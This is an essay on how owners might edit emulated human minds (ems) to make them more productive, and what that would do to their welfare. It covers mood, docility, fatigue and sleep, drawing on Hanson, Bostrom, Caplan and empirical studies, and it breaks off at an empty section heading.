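# Editing emulated minds for productivity and its effects on welfare

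## What an emulated worker is and what could be edited

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of running a person's mind as software. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its cells and connections, and run it. The model would then think and act as that person would. Such a model is usually called an emulation, or em for short. Nobody has yet made one of a human.

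An emulation could do a person's job, and its owner could alter it. A productivity edit is a change to an emulation's parameters or structure meant to raise the amount or quality of its work. For example, the owner of an emulated accountant might try to remove her tiredness or boredom, or make her care more about the accounts. The question is whether the edit would leave her better or worse off, and whether she could tell.

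### From brain to worker

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation reproduces the original's outputs by any method, while an emulation produces them by running the same internal chain of causes at a chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on one person's diary may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The distinction also matters for welfare, because a program that only imitates complaints about tiredness gives little reason to think that anyone is tired, while one that reproduces the processes behind the complaints gives rather more.

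To make an emulation, researchers would first record activity in living brains to learn how neurons behave during perception, decision-making and movement. They would chemically preserve a brain after death, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software would trace each neuron from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes, to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers would then assign numerical values to the neurons and to the synapses, the junctions between them, to represent how easily each neuron fires and how strongly it acts on others. They would adjust these values until the model's activity matched the recordings. Finally, they would connect the model to a robotic or virtual body so that it could sense and move.

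The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), worked out what an economy of such workers might look like. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he explained the idea to Horgan by comparing it to keeping old software running. A company with a useful program on an obsolete machine can write an emulator that makes a new machine behave like the old one. The program will then run on the new machine even if no one remembers how the program works.

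The finished emulation, or "em", is a computer file, so its owner can copy it, save it and change the speed at which it runs. A copy starts with the same memories and habits as the original, but its experiences differ from then on. Hanson reckons that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. An em running at a thousand times human speed, which he calls a kilo-em, would get through an eight-hour day in about 29 seconds. He expects most of the work to be done by copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire when it finishes. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, likewise treats emulations as cheaply copied labour that could replace people in almost every kind of job.

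From here on, we assume that a faithful emulation is conscious and can feel tired, bored or content much as the original person did. Philosophers dispute this. Some hold that the right pattern of processing is enough for experience, whatever carries it out, while others hold that experience needs living tissue or some physical property that digital computers lack. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), objected that Hanson's whole analysis tacitly assumes that "ems are just as human as you or me".

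### The state of the technology

Emulation work has reached worms and flies. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, yet Zanichelli and colleagues found no dataset that records 90% of those neurons at once. A recent model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl and some basic sensing. In September 2026, Google Research announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, made with the Janelia Research Campus. The map has over 166,000 neurons, and hobbyists had it playing video games within days, according to Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026). Mineault answered in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. A startup, Eon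 Systems, claims to run that loop with a model of some 125,000 fly neurons in a virtual body, and plans a mouse within two years, but it had not released the part that joins brain to body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Stanford researchers want to build a digital twin of the human brain from data they will spend five years collecting, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the plan is useful or feasible.

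Current models also lack much of what an editor would want to edit. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond, and they play a large part in alertness, motivation and mood. Zanichelli and colleagues report that modellers still mostly leave them out. Their own minimum standard for an emulation includes several neuromodulator systems that interact and feed back on each other. A model good enough to be an emulated worker would therefore contain mechanisms for tiredness and motivation that today's fly models mostly lack.

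### Four ways to get a more productive worker

Suppose an emulated accountant has been checking invoices since 9 a.m. By 4 p.m. she is tired and has begun to miss errors. Her owner can respond in four ways.

Instead of editing the accountant's mind, the owner can scan and copy a different accountant who is still sharp at four o'clock. Hanson expects intense selection, with most wages going to copies of the thousand most productive people, who would be about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists. He expects them to be gritty, conscientious, calm, early-rising workaholics who work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. An owner might also select for docility. Selection is limited, however, to minds that some human already has.

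The owner can also keep the same accountant but **run an earlier copy** of her, such as the version saved at nine o'clock, which is called rollback. She is fresh but remembers nothing of the day's invoices, so somebody has to leave her notes. Her mind works exactly as before, so she will be tired again by four. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that does this routinely to an emulation named Emma. The company tests which saved states suit which tasks and finds that, for much bureaucratic work, Emma does best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday.

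**Changing a parameter.** Part of the accountant's sleepiness comes from adenosine, a substance that builds up in the brain during waking hours and reduces the activity that keeps her alert. Coffee helps because caffeine blocks adenosine's receptors. In an emulation, an engineer could do the digital equivalent of giving her a drug by turning down the number that sets how strongly those receptors respond. The accountant would then reach four o'clock remembering the whole day but feeling much less drowsy. If the engineer restored the number, the drowsiness would return.

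The engineer could also **remove or rewire a circuit**, the counterpart of surgery, by deleting the cells and connections through which long hours make the accountant drowsy or make effort unpleasant. No setting could then bring her tiredness back, and only a copy made before the edit could still get tired.

Only parameter changes and rewiring are productivity edits, since selection and rollback leave every mind working as it did. The distinction between them is less firm in software than in medicine. Setting a connection's strength to zero has the same effect as cutting it, and an owner with a good archive can reverse even a deletion by restoring an older copy, though the accountant then loses everything she has learned since that copy was made. Whether a capacity is reduced or removed altogether matters more for her welfare than which kind of edit was used.

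The effects of parameter changes may also be unstable. The standard set by Zanichelli and colleagues requires an emulation to include plasticity, the continual growth, pruning and re-weighting of connections. An emulated brain could therefore adapt to altered receptors, much as coffee drinkers build up a tolerance to caffeine, and an edit that works for an afternoon might fade or have a different effect within a month.

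Since no human emulation exists, all the evidence about these edits comes from analogy. The closest analogies to a parameter change are drugs and brain stimulation, and the closest to rewiring are surgery, brain injury, and animals with altered genes or circuits. Neither analogy is exact. A swallowed drug reaches the heart and gut as well as the brain, while an edit could change one type of receptor in one region, so the side effects of drugs may overstate the harm an edit would do. They may also understate it, because a drug wears off, while an owner could keep a setting in place for decades of subjective time.

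### How much could an editor change?

Hanson argues that engineers could not usefully reorganise an em "beyond a limited set of tweaks", because complex brains remain poorly understood. He bases this view on a comparison with old software. Emulation is attractive because it needs no understanding of how the mind works, but people who copy a program without understanding it are badly placed to improve it.

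Recent work on connectomes gives this some support. Agencia SINC, in *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable*, concludes that as the maps grow, it becomes clearer that explaining a brain takes much more than mapping it. Mineault notes that the fly map leaves out the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, and the electrical properties of each neuron. An editor would be adjusting quantities like these.

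"Limited" edits could still be numerous. Hanson forecasts very low wages for a time when a thousand people have been scanned and a thousand useful mind tweaks are available. A thousand tweaks allow 499,500 pairs, as well as larger combinations.

Even if Hanson is right that engineers wouldn't know what a change will do, they could find out by trial and error. An engineer could save the accountant, make two copies, alter one number in one of them, give both the same invoices and compare the results. If the altered copy does worse, she deletes it and tries another number. If it does better, she keeps it and builds on it. A drug trial has to average over many people because no two patients are alike, but here the control is the same person in the same starting state. Testing every one of those 499,500 pairs for an eight-hour day would take about 456 years of subjective time, which a thousand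 kilo-ems working in parallel would finish in four hours.

People already think about brain models in this way. Zanichelli and colleagues mention clinicians who see emulation as a fast and cheap way to test neurological and psychiatric treatments. Blind adjustment has already worked on a small scale in a model of the fly brain. Mineault describes a 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues in which every neuron had identical settings and the researchers fitted a single global constant by trial and error. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons correctly predicted which other neurons a fly needs to start feeding. The researchers didn't need a theory of the fly's brain to set the constant, though fitting one constant in a fly model is far simpler than adjusting an emulated accountant's motivation.

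The reply seems strong against Hanson's claim about small changes, but much weaker for thorough redesign. Trial and error works when a small step produces a small, measurable improvement. Fatigue and attention look like promising targets because even crude chemicals change them in living people. A redesign that brings a benefit only after a hundred coordinated changes would be very hard to find by trial and error.

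Experiments are cheap mainly when the effects are quick to measure. The accountant's errors per hour can be measured within the hour, but a slow loss of interest in friends might take a year to appear. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so running the accountant faster saves calendar time but almost no money. Following an edited copy through a subjective year would take 1,095 times as much computing as following it through one eight-hour day. An owner who pays for the computing and sells the output therefore has a reason to stop after the day, and edits with slow side effects would tend to pass the test.

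If emulations are conscious, someone experiences every failed trial. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company corrects Emma by trial-and-error changes to her connections and parameters. She spends the equivalent of several million years in disordered processing before her mind resembles that of a person dreaming or in psychosis, and about another million before she thinks coherently. These figures are invented, and a scan of one healthy person should start much closer to working order than Emma, who starts from an average of thousands of brains. But finding a useful edit would still mean trying a great many bad ones. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 supercomputer study of Parkinson's disease that mentions in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on human subjects, have no limitations. That would be a bad rule for conscious emulations, though it is reasonable for a model that feels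 nothing.

### What would count as better or worse for her

Whether an edit harms the accountant depends partly on what makes a life go well, and philosophers give three main answers.

Hedonism is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. If the edit spares her a weary afternoon and doesn't reduce her pleasure, a hedonist counts it as a gain.

According to desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are fulfilled. An edit can change those desires too.

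According to objective-list theory, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and play, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. An accountant who never tires, and so never stops work for the evening, might be missing several of them even if she is cheerful.

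## Would owners choose happy workers?

An owner who edits the accountant to get more work out of her might make her happier or more miserable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), that the outcome would depend on which was more profitable.

Bostrom's argument begins with hedonic tone, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels overall. He says it would be easy to adjust in an emulation, using the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. We therefore can't tell how an emulation would feel during a life of endless work by imagining ourselves in its place. In the economy he considers, investors own the emulations and want the highest return, so they would choose whichever feelings were most productive in each job.

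For the same reason, he doesn't think we can learn much from surveys of living people. People around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. But their feelings depend partly on circumstances an emulation would not share, and partly on brain chemistry that her owner could change.

### Can an owner set mood by itself?

An owner could probably use trial and error to find settings that change an emulation's mood, but might not find any that change only mood. If the same circuits produce pleasure, energy and interest in the task, the owner has to choose between combinations of the three rather than adjust each one separately.

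This difficulty doesn't weaken Bostrom's argument much, because the owner can still pick the most productive combination. He can ignore mood and keep whichever edited copy of the accountant makes the fewest errors, and she will have whatever mood comes with that edit. The difficulty matters more to an owner who wants his workers to be happy. If mood has its own setting, he can make the accountant happier without harming her work, but otherwise he may have to give up some output.

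The argument also doesn't cover cases where mood has no effect on output. An owner who cares only about returns then has no reason to prefer one mood to another, so habit, law or a little kindness could determine which mood the workers have.

### Who does the choosing?

Bostrom's model, which describes a competitive economy with little regulation, assumes that investors would do the adjusting. The law might not allow it. In *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that control over a person's pain, actions and income are separate property rights. A modern employer buys some control over what a worker does, but no right to hurt her. A legal system could likewise let a company direct an emulation's work but not alter her mood.

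Hanson expects the first emulations to come from well-paid volunteers, scanned at the peak of their careers in a world that forbids slavery. Caplan thinks most people would not see emulations as human, and that the law would follow public opinion. He expects us to treat them worse than we treat other mammals, and on Econlib he compares this to how we treat characters in a video game. This doesn't trouble him because he believes emulations would not be conscious.

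Emulations who owned themselves could refuse a setting that made them profitable but miserable. They might not be able to keep refusing, because they would have to compete with emulations who accepted it. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes where such competition might lead, in a scenario called All-Work-And-No-Fun.

Emulations could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population might double within days. No economy could grow that fast for long, so average income would fall until most emulations could barely afford to make another copy. Any time spent not earning would then mean fewer copies. If two groups start at the same size and the one that takes no leisure makes 101 copies for every 100 made by the other, it will be twice as large as the other after 70 rounds of copying. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting among the things that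 people enjoy for their own sake and that might disappear. What remains might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery, work of a drab and repetitive nature".

Nobody has to force anyone to work in this scenario. Bostrom thinks at least some people alive today would gladly give up leisure if they were uploaded and could multiply by giving it up. The others need not die out, but they would become an ever smaller share of the population. He argues that only a single authority with no rivals could prevent this, for example by taxing the ways of life that crowd out the others. He aims to weaken the belief that evolution can be relied on to lead somewhere good, not to predict that this will happen.

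The scenario mainly describes what emulations would do with their time, and leaves open how they would feel. Peter McCluskey, on his blog Bayesian Investor, replied in 2017 that he isn't very worried, because minds could be designed to enjoy work. He suspects that much of the unpleasantness of work arises because we evolved to think about the near future, while a modern career requires planning years ahead. He does see risks. If the ability to enjoy anything takes even a little storage and computing power, that small disadvantage could add up over many generations of copies. His reply should satisfy a hedonist if the enjoyment is real, but an objective-list theorist would still say that the workers had lost friendship and art.

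### Which mood would pay?

Bostrom gives reasons for and against expecting owners to choose happy workers. Most people are at least moderately happy, in most times and places, which might suggest that moderate happiness is useful and would remain so. But it was useful to hunter-gatherers on the savanna, who faced different problems from an emulated office worker.

Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved as a signal. A cheerful person appears healthy, well liked and confident about the future, and others want such people as friends and allies. If so, we may be happier than is useful for work, and an owner with no use for the signal could turn the cheerfulness down. Happy workers might also waste energy, or have creative ideas that their employer doesn't want. He wonders whether a "sullen or anxious fixation" on avoiding mistakes would be the most productive attitude in most jobs.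 He asks the reader to imagine running on a steep treadmill, exhausted, with more than 49 years until the next break, which will also be the moment of death.

On the other hand, emulations need not be ill, hungry or in pain, and beautiful virtual surroundings would cost little. If joyful eagerness were the most productive state, their world "could be quite paradisiacal". Bostrom doesn't say which outcome is more likely. He claims only that we do not know the gloomy possibilities to be false.

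The signalling idea applies better to jobs that involve dealing with people, such as sales, where a worker's cheerfulness still influences customers, than to jobs done alone, such as checking invoices.

### The dispute over docility

In 2016, Caplan and Hanson argued about what kind of personality owners would want. They agreed that owners in a competitive economy would look for the most productive combination of people to scan, mental tweaks and training.

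Caplan asked on Econlib why owners wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. He argued that docile workers save owners the resources they would spend frightening rebellious ones into compliance. Slave owners, he noted, sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason.

Hanson replied in *My Caplan Turing Test* (Overcoming Bias) that docility doesn't describe today's most productive workers very well. It also seems a poor fit for jobs that require creativity, careful thought, initiative or persuasion. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on the same blog, he added that he had used dozens of articles on worker productivity and had never seen a claim that robot-like workers do best. He found no data on docility in slaves. In personality research, docility is part of a trait called passivity,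 which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive.

Caplan also considered whether owners might use terror. In a later exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson said that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour. Caplan answered that the research behind this claim is about workers who can quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and built a bomb quickly under threat of death. This is a single case, and it doesn't show how much the scientists were driven by fear rather than other motives.

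Caplan also argues that owners of emulations would have less need to offer rewards because they could find out what their workers are capable of. If an owner doesn't know what a slave can do, high quotas lead to a lot of pointless punishment, so it makes sense to offer rewards as well. But an owner of emulations could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and hold every other copy to that standard. McCluskey objected in a comment under Caplan's post that this works only if tasks stay much the same. An owner who checked once a day on workers running at high speed would see them only about once every three or four years of their time.

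Caplan's two proposals are in tension. If docile workers are cheaper because nobody has to scare them, an owner who has them has little reason to terrorize them. Docility is also weak evidence of how a worker feels, since an obedient worker may be content or wretched.

Hanson seems right about complex jobs, at least if owners can only select from existing people. His case is weaker if they can also edit minds. Docility and neuroticism go together in humans, but an editor might find a way to make the accountant compliant without making her anxious. Hanson's evidence on slavery also comes from what he calls a quick review. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the blogger Bradley Hansen called some of the review's statements simply wrong and others open to dispute.

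Hanson concedes in his review that slaves on plantations plausibly produced more when their owners threatened them with pain. Making workers miserable may therefore sometimes have been profitable when the work was simple and easy to monitor.

### What mood does to people's output

In *Happiness and productivity*, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi tested whether happier people produce more. They paid people in a laboratory for each correct answer on a mathematical task. In the main experiment, they showed a comedy clip to a randomly chosen group and a neutral clip to the others. In another, they handed out fruit, chocolate and drinks. The people they had made happier were about 12% more productive. The researchers also studied people who had recently had a bereavement or an illness in the family, and found that lower happiness went with lower productivity. This result is harder to interpret, because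 grief affects people in other ways besides their mood.

*Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (Bellet, De Neve and Ward, 2022) studied the 1,793 telephone sales workers at British Telecom. Every week for six months, the workers received an email asking how happy they had felt, and answered by clicking on one of five faces. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10 and compared them with each person's sales, using a final sample of 1,157 workers.

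Making sales may cheer people up, so a simple comparison would not show that happiness caused the sales. The researchers therefore looked for something that affected sales only through the workers' mood, and they used the weather outside the window. The company's 11 call centres were spread across Britain and each took calls from the whole country, so bad weather at one centre had little connection to the mood of its customers. Glass covered between 3% and 59% of the buildings' outside walls. Gloomy weather had almost no effect on sales in buildings with few windows, but in those with many, each additional daily instance of fog, rain or snow reduced the week's sales by about 1.5%.

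The researchers estimate that one extra point of happiness led to about three more sales a week, a rise of roughly 12% from a base of 25. When workers were happier, they mostly turned more of their calls into sales and didn't work longer hours. An earlier version of the study, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020), gave estimates of about 8% to 10% per point, so the figure depends on the method.

The gains came mainly from selling bundles of products and persuading existing customers to sign new contracts. The effect on routine order-taking was negligible. The researchers suggest that good moods help mostly by improving social and emotional skills, and that happiness may be a distraction in some jobs. A working paper by Coviello and colleagues, cited in the 2020 version, studied American call-centre workers with mostly non-sales jobs and found that those in better moods worked more slowly. That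 study measured mood differently and counted calls instead of sales, so it doesn't directly contradict the British one.

An owner of emulated salespeople would have some reason to keep them cheerful. Mood might matter less for emulated accountants, whose work seems more like order-taking, but the laboratory results show that mood can affect performance on a mathematical task, even when there is no customer to persuade.

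### Why this can't settle what an editor would choose

A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to gloomy weather lowered the British workers' happiness by only about 0.2 points and their sales by about 2.5%. The figure of 12% per point comes from scaling up this small change. It describes how productivity varies with happiness near the workers' existing mood, but an owner would want to know the level of happiness at which productivity peaks.

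Two invented curves show the difference. Let *x* be the number of points by which a worker's happiness exceeds 4, which was about the average in the study. Suppose her weekly sales are either 25 + 3*x* − 0.25*x*² or 25 + 3*x* − 0.75*x*². On the first curve, sales rise to 34 at the top of the scale, where happiness is 10. On the second, they peak at 28 when happiness is 6, then fall to 16 at the top of the scale. But if her happiness rises only from 4 to 4.2, the curves differ by just 0.02 sales a week, far too little to notice. To maximize sales, an owner would raise happiness to 10 on the first curve but only to 6 on the second. Neither curve covers happiness beyond the top of the scale, which an edited emulation might reach.

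The workers were also unhappy to begin with, and their most common answer was the saddest face. Perhaps relieving misery helps people sell, but making contented people blissful does not.

No one tested the alternative that worries Bostrom, a state of anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. A worker who feels low on a rainy day is not in that state, and someone editing an emulated mind might be able to make it steadier and more focused than any natural mood.

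Finally, the British study compared each worker with herself in other weeks, so it shows the effect of being happier than usual. An edit could instead raise an emulated worker's usual mood for years. If people sell more in a good week because it is better than their other weeks, a permanent rise in mood might not increase sales, and an owner would then have no financial reason to pay for it.

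## Fatigue and sleep

Tiredness is an obvious target for editing because it limits how long anyone can work. By four o'clock, an emulated accountant feels weary and is missing errors, and later she needs sleep to recover. The feeling, the fall in performance and the need for recovery usually occur together, but an edit could remove any one of them and leave the other two.

If engineers removed only the feeling of fatigue, she would still miss errors at four o'clock but would not feel tired. If they removed only the fall in performance, her work would stay accurate while she felt exhausted, and an owner who looked only at the accounts would see nothing wrong. Even without a need for recovery, she might still get sleepy at midnight because her daily clock would keep running. *Frontal synaptic plasticity* (Iino and Shi, 2025) explains that sleep depends on this clock as well as on a pressure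 that builds up during waking hours.

### Why mental work is tiring

*An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (2013) proposed that fatigue is a signal about what else we could be doing. This was an alternative to an older theory that self-control uses up some general fuel, such as blood sugar. The accountant can't use the same mental machinery to check invoices and plan her weekend at the same time. In the newer model, her brain keeps comparing the value of the invoices with that of the alternatives, and she feels what she gives up by carrying on as effort.

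Daydreaming is an alternative to work that is always available and immediately pleasant. According to *Feeling the force*, a study of simulated workdays, the model implies that a hard task has a higher opportunity cost than an easy one because it leaves less room for daydreaming. If the reward is fixed, the balance between reward and opportunity cost gets worse the longer the task lasts, and people should start to put in less effort. On this view, a tired worker has not lost any ability. This is supported by the fact that exhausted people tend to do better for a larger reward.

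*A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions* (Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to the theory that fatigue prompts people to switch to something better. The brain could switch without making anyone feel tired. The theory also fits badly with burnout and depression, in which fatigue stops people from enjoying the alternatives.

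The philosophical paper *When do we experience effort?* (Holton and Holton, 2026) adds a case about cycling up a steep hill to a party. Hearing that Beyoncé has turned up makes the ride far more worthwhile, but it is still an effort. But a difficult book can stop feeling effortful once it becomes gripping, even though the television is as tempting as before. A cost theory therefore seems to need one measure of cost for the hill and another for the book. Holton and Holton suggest that effort is what we feel when we resist a signal such as pain, hunger or fatigue. A runner who stops is still tired but no longer feels effort.

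If they are right, much of the unpleasantness of the accountant's afternoon comes from having to work while tired. Letting her stop working would remove that part as surely as an edit would.

### The glutamate experiment

Wiehler and colleagues think that long mental work changes the brain's chemistry. They had 40 people spend 6.25 hours on two computer tasks in which a new letter appeared every 1.6 seconds. In the first task, the letter's colour told people whether to classify it as a vowel or consonant, or as upper or lower case. In the second, they had to say whether the letter matched an earlier one. For 24 people, the rule in the first task changed often, and in the second they had to compare each letter with the one three steps back. For the other 16, the rule rarely changed, and they only had to compare each letter with the previous one.

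Between blocks of letters, everyone chose either a small reward with a small drawback or €50 with a larger one. The larger drawback could be a longer wait for the money, half an hour of extra mental work, half an hour on an exercise bike, or a greater risk of getting nothing.

Both groups said they were growing more tired, with no significant difference between them. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point per session over the five sessions, again with no detectable difference. The groups differed only in their choices. As the day went on, people with the hard tasks increasingly took the smaller reward to avoid waiting or effort, while people with the easy tasks did not. Their attitude to risk stayed the same.

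So people can keep performing well after hard work has changed what they are willing to do. The equal ratings of tiredness are weaker evidence, because the groups were small and people aren't very good at rating their own fatigue. For an owner, the change in choices could matter more than the errors. Late in the day, an accountant might enter every invoice correctly but decide not to look into an odd one.

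The researchers also scanned the participants' brains. By the end of the day, the people with hard tasks had more glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to excite one another, in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps control attention and planning. The researchers found no such difference in the visual cortex. They suggest that glutamate builds up during hard mental work and could become toxic, so the brain makes this region harder to use until it has cleared the excess.

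Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, argues that glutamate could not have built up outside the cells, where it would be dangerous. The scans showed a difference in glutamate of about 10% between the groups given hard and easy tasks, which he converts to roughly 1 millimole per litre of brain tissue. The space between cells makes up only a fifth of the cortex, so the concentration there would have to reach about 5 millimoles per litre. About a hundredth of that concentration kills neurons within minutes. The researchers also took no scan before work began, and the difference arose mainly because glutamate fell in the group with easy tasks. Möller suggests those people may have got used to the work, but he still thinks hard mental work might use up some resource in the brain.

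The behavioural result seems sound, but later research has not settled its cause. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* links the greatest mental effort to intermediate levels of glutamate, which doesn't fit a simple rule that more glutamate means more fatigue. Monai (2026), in *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, proposes that the brain gradually loses control of the balance of potassium and other ions around its cells, but found no direct test of this idea.

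The cause of fatigue matters for the accountant's welfare. If fatigue protects neurons from a harmful chemical, she doesn't need that protection, because a computer has no neurons. A simple emulation might leave out the chemistry, so that she never tires in this way, or include a stand-in for it, so that she behaves like the original person. An engineer could then set the stand-in to zero without damaging anything. But if Kurzban and Myers are right, the same edit would remove a useful running estimate of what else is worth doing.

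It might also be hard to remove fatigue without changing motivation. Soutschek and Tobler (2020), in *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex before people chose whether to do mental work. The disruption reduced fatigue after repeated effort, but it also made people weigh effort more heavily against reward. A similar edit might make an emulated worker less tired but also less willing to start work. However, magnetic pulses affect a whole patch of cortex, and an editor could target something smaller.

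### How sleep resets the brain

The need for sleep is harder to dismiss as a mere signal. According to the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, we sleep to undo a side effect of learning. Learning while awake strengthens synapses and adds new ones. This can't continue indefinitely, because a network whose connections are all near their maximum strength has little room to store anything new. Strong connections also make neurons in the sleeping cortex switch on and off together, producing the large slow waves of deep sleep. During this sleep most synapses weaken, although the brain may reactivate and spare those that hold important new memories. As the synapses weaken, the slow waves shrink and the pressure to sleep falls.

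In *Sleep pressure modulates single-neuron synapse number in zebrafish*, Suppermpool, Lyons and colleagues (2024) tested this by counting synapses on individual neurons in living fish larvae. They made the synapses glow and photographed the same neurons repeatedly. In a brain region that handles vision, the average neuron had 137 synapses in the morning, 153 near the end of the day and 146 after a night's sleep. Not all neurons followed this pattern, and many of one type gained synapses at night.

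The researchers then kept some larvae awake for four hours at the start of the night by nudging them with a paintbrush. Their neurons gained 2.8 synapses an hour while the larvae were awake and lost 2.2 an hour once they slept. Undisturbed larvae lost synapses only in the first part of the night, when the pressure to sleep was high.

Larvae that slept during the day because of melatonin or clonidine, a drug that reduces the alerting chemical noradrenaline, went on gaining synapses. They lost synapses only when the researchers combined clonidine with a drug that imitates adenosine. If adenosine also helps to start the resetting, turning down the accountant's adenosine receptors to make her less drowsy might interfere with it. The researchers didn't try blocking adenosine, so this is only a possibility.

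A mouse experiment by Sawada and colleagues supports the link in the other direction, from synaptic strength to sleep. Iino and Shi, who both worked on the experiment, report that artificially strengthening synapses in the prefrontal cortex made mice sleep longer and more deeply. Doing the same in the visual cortex had no effect on sleep. The enlarged prefrontal synapses shrank again after the mice slept. Other researchers have found no change in synaptic strength across sleep and waking, or even strengthening during sleep. Sleep probably weakens some synapses, but it doesn't weaken them all equally.

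### Which kinds of recovery would an emulation need?

A faithful emulation would share the brain's plasticity, so it would probably also need to reset its connections. Engineers could try to do this without sleep by pausing the accountant and weakening every connection by a few per cent. The zebrafish results suggest that this would be too crude, because different types of neuron change in different directions. It would be safer to let her sleep and run her faster while she does. Like any speed-up, this would save time but almost no money.

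An emulated mind would inherit the human brain's use of sleep to store memories. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hippocampus, which records recent events, replays them during sleep and helps the cortex store them more permanently. An emulated accountant edited never to sleep might remember this morning's invoices but be slow to turn a month of them into a better understanding of the business. Similar replay happens during quiet waking, so regular pauses might provide some of the same benefit, though nobody knows how much.

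Sleep may also help clear chemical waste from the brain. Monai notes that the space between brain cells shrinks when mice wake up, which fits the idea that fluid moves more freely during sleep. A computer model doesn't produce this waste unless its makers choose to include it, so an emulation wouldn't need to sleep for that reason.

### People who need less sleep

A few people need much less sleep than others. *Total Wake* describes families whose members sleep four to six hours a night, feel well rested and show none of the disorders that usually accompany chronic sleep loss. Some carry a variant of the gene ADRB1, which affects a receptor for noradrenaline. Mice with the same variant slept about 55 minutes less than normal mice. In another family, two people with a variant of DEC2 slept 6.25 hours on average.

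In 2025, researchers linked another gene, SIK3, to natural short sleep in humans. *Partial activation of salt-inducible kinase 3 delays the onset of wakefulness* reports that an altered form of the gene has the opposite effect in mice, making them sleep longer and with stronger slow waves. Small changes to one molecule can apparently raise or lower the need for sleep.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to reduce an emulation's sleep. If the accountant needed five hours instead of eight, she would have 19 waking hours a day instead of 16, a gain of 19%. ADRB1 is also a promising target because an emulation might well model the receptor it affects. DEC2 is less promising because it controls the activity of other genes, and a model of the brain's wiring might leave gene activity out.

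The evidence from short sleepers is thin. Yook, Rizwan and colleagues (2021), in *Some Twist of Molecular Circuitry Fast Forwards Overnight Sleep Hours*, found only 12 articles to analyse, even with animal studies included. Short sleepers' brains also developed with their genetic variants from before birth, and an adult brain might respond differently to a sudden change. Perhaps short sleepers recover faster, or build up less that sleep needs to reset, but they still sleep, so they don't show that a human brain can do without recovery.

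### What happens when a warning is missing

People born unable to feel pain show what can happen when someone loses a warning of danger but still faces the danger. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion* describes a boy whose condition was noticed at 15 months, when hot liquid burned his face and body and he seemed to feel nothing. He later fractured his skull several times by hitting his head. In *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity*, three of five patients had bitten off the tip of their tongue as children, and three had broken limbs.

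The absence of pain can mislead other people too. *When Pain Cannot Protect* (Rangith, 2026) describes a psychiatric patient with insensitivity to pain whose self-harm became more severe. Clinicians usually judge risk partly by signs of pain and distress, which she might not show. An owner who relied on emulated workers to say when they needed rest would have the same problem with an accountant who never felt tired.

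Careful monitoring can replace some of what the warning did. In a related condition that also prevents sweating, nearly 20% of affected children once died before the age of three, partly because of overheating. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* credits early diagnosis and close supervision for much better results in recent years. The accountant's owner could likewise track the strength of her neural connections and put her to sleep when they grew too strong. He could also restore an earlier copy of her after a mistake, which doctors can't do for a human patient. But somebody would have to know what to measure, and the accountant would depend on her owner to act on it.

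### How much is a tireless worker worth?

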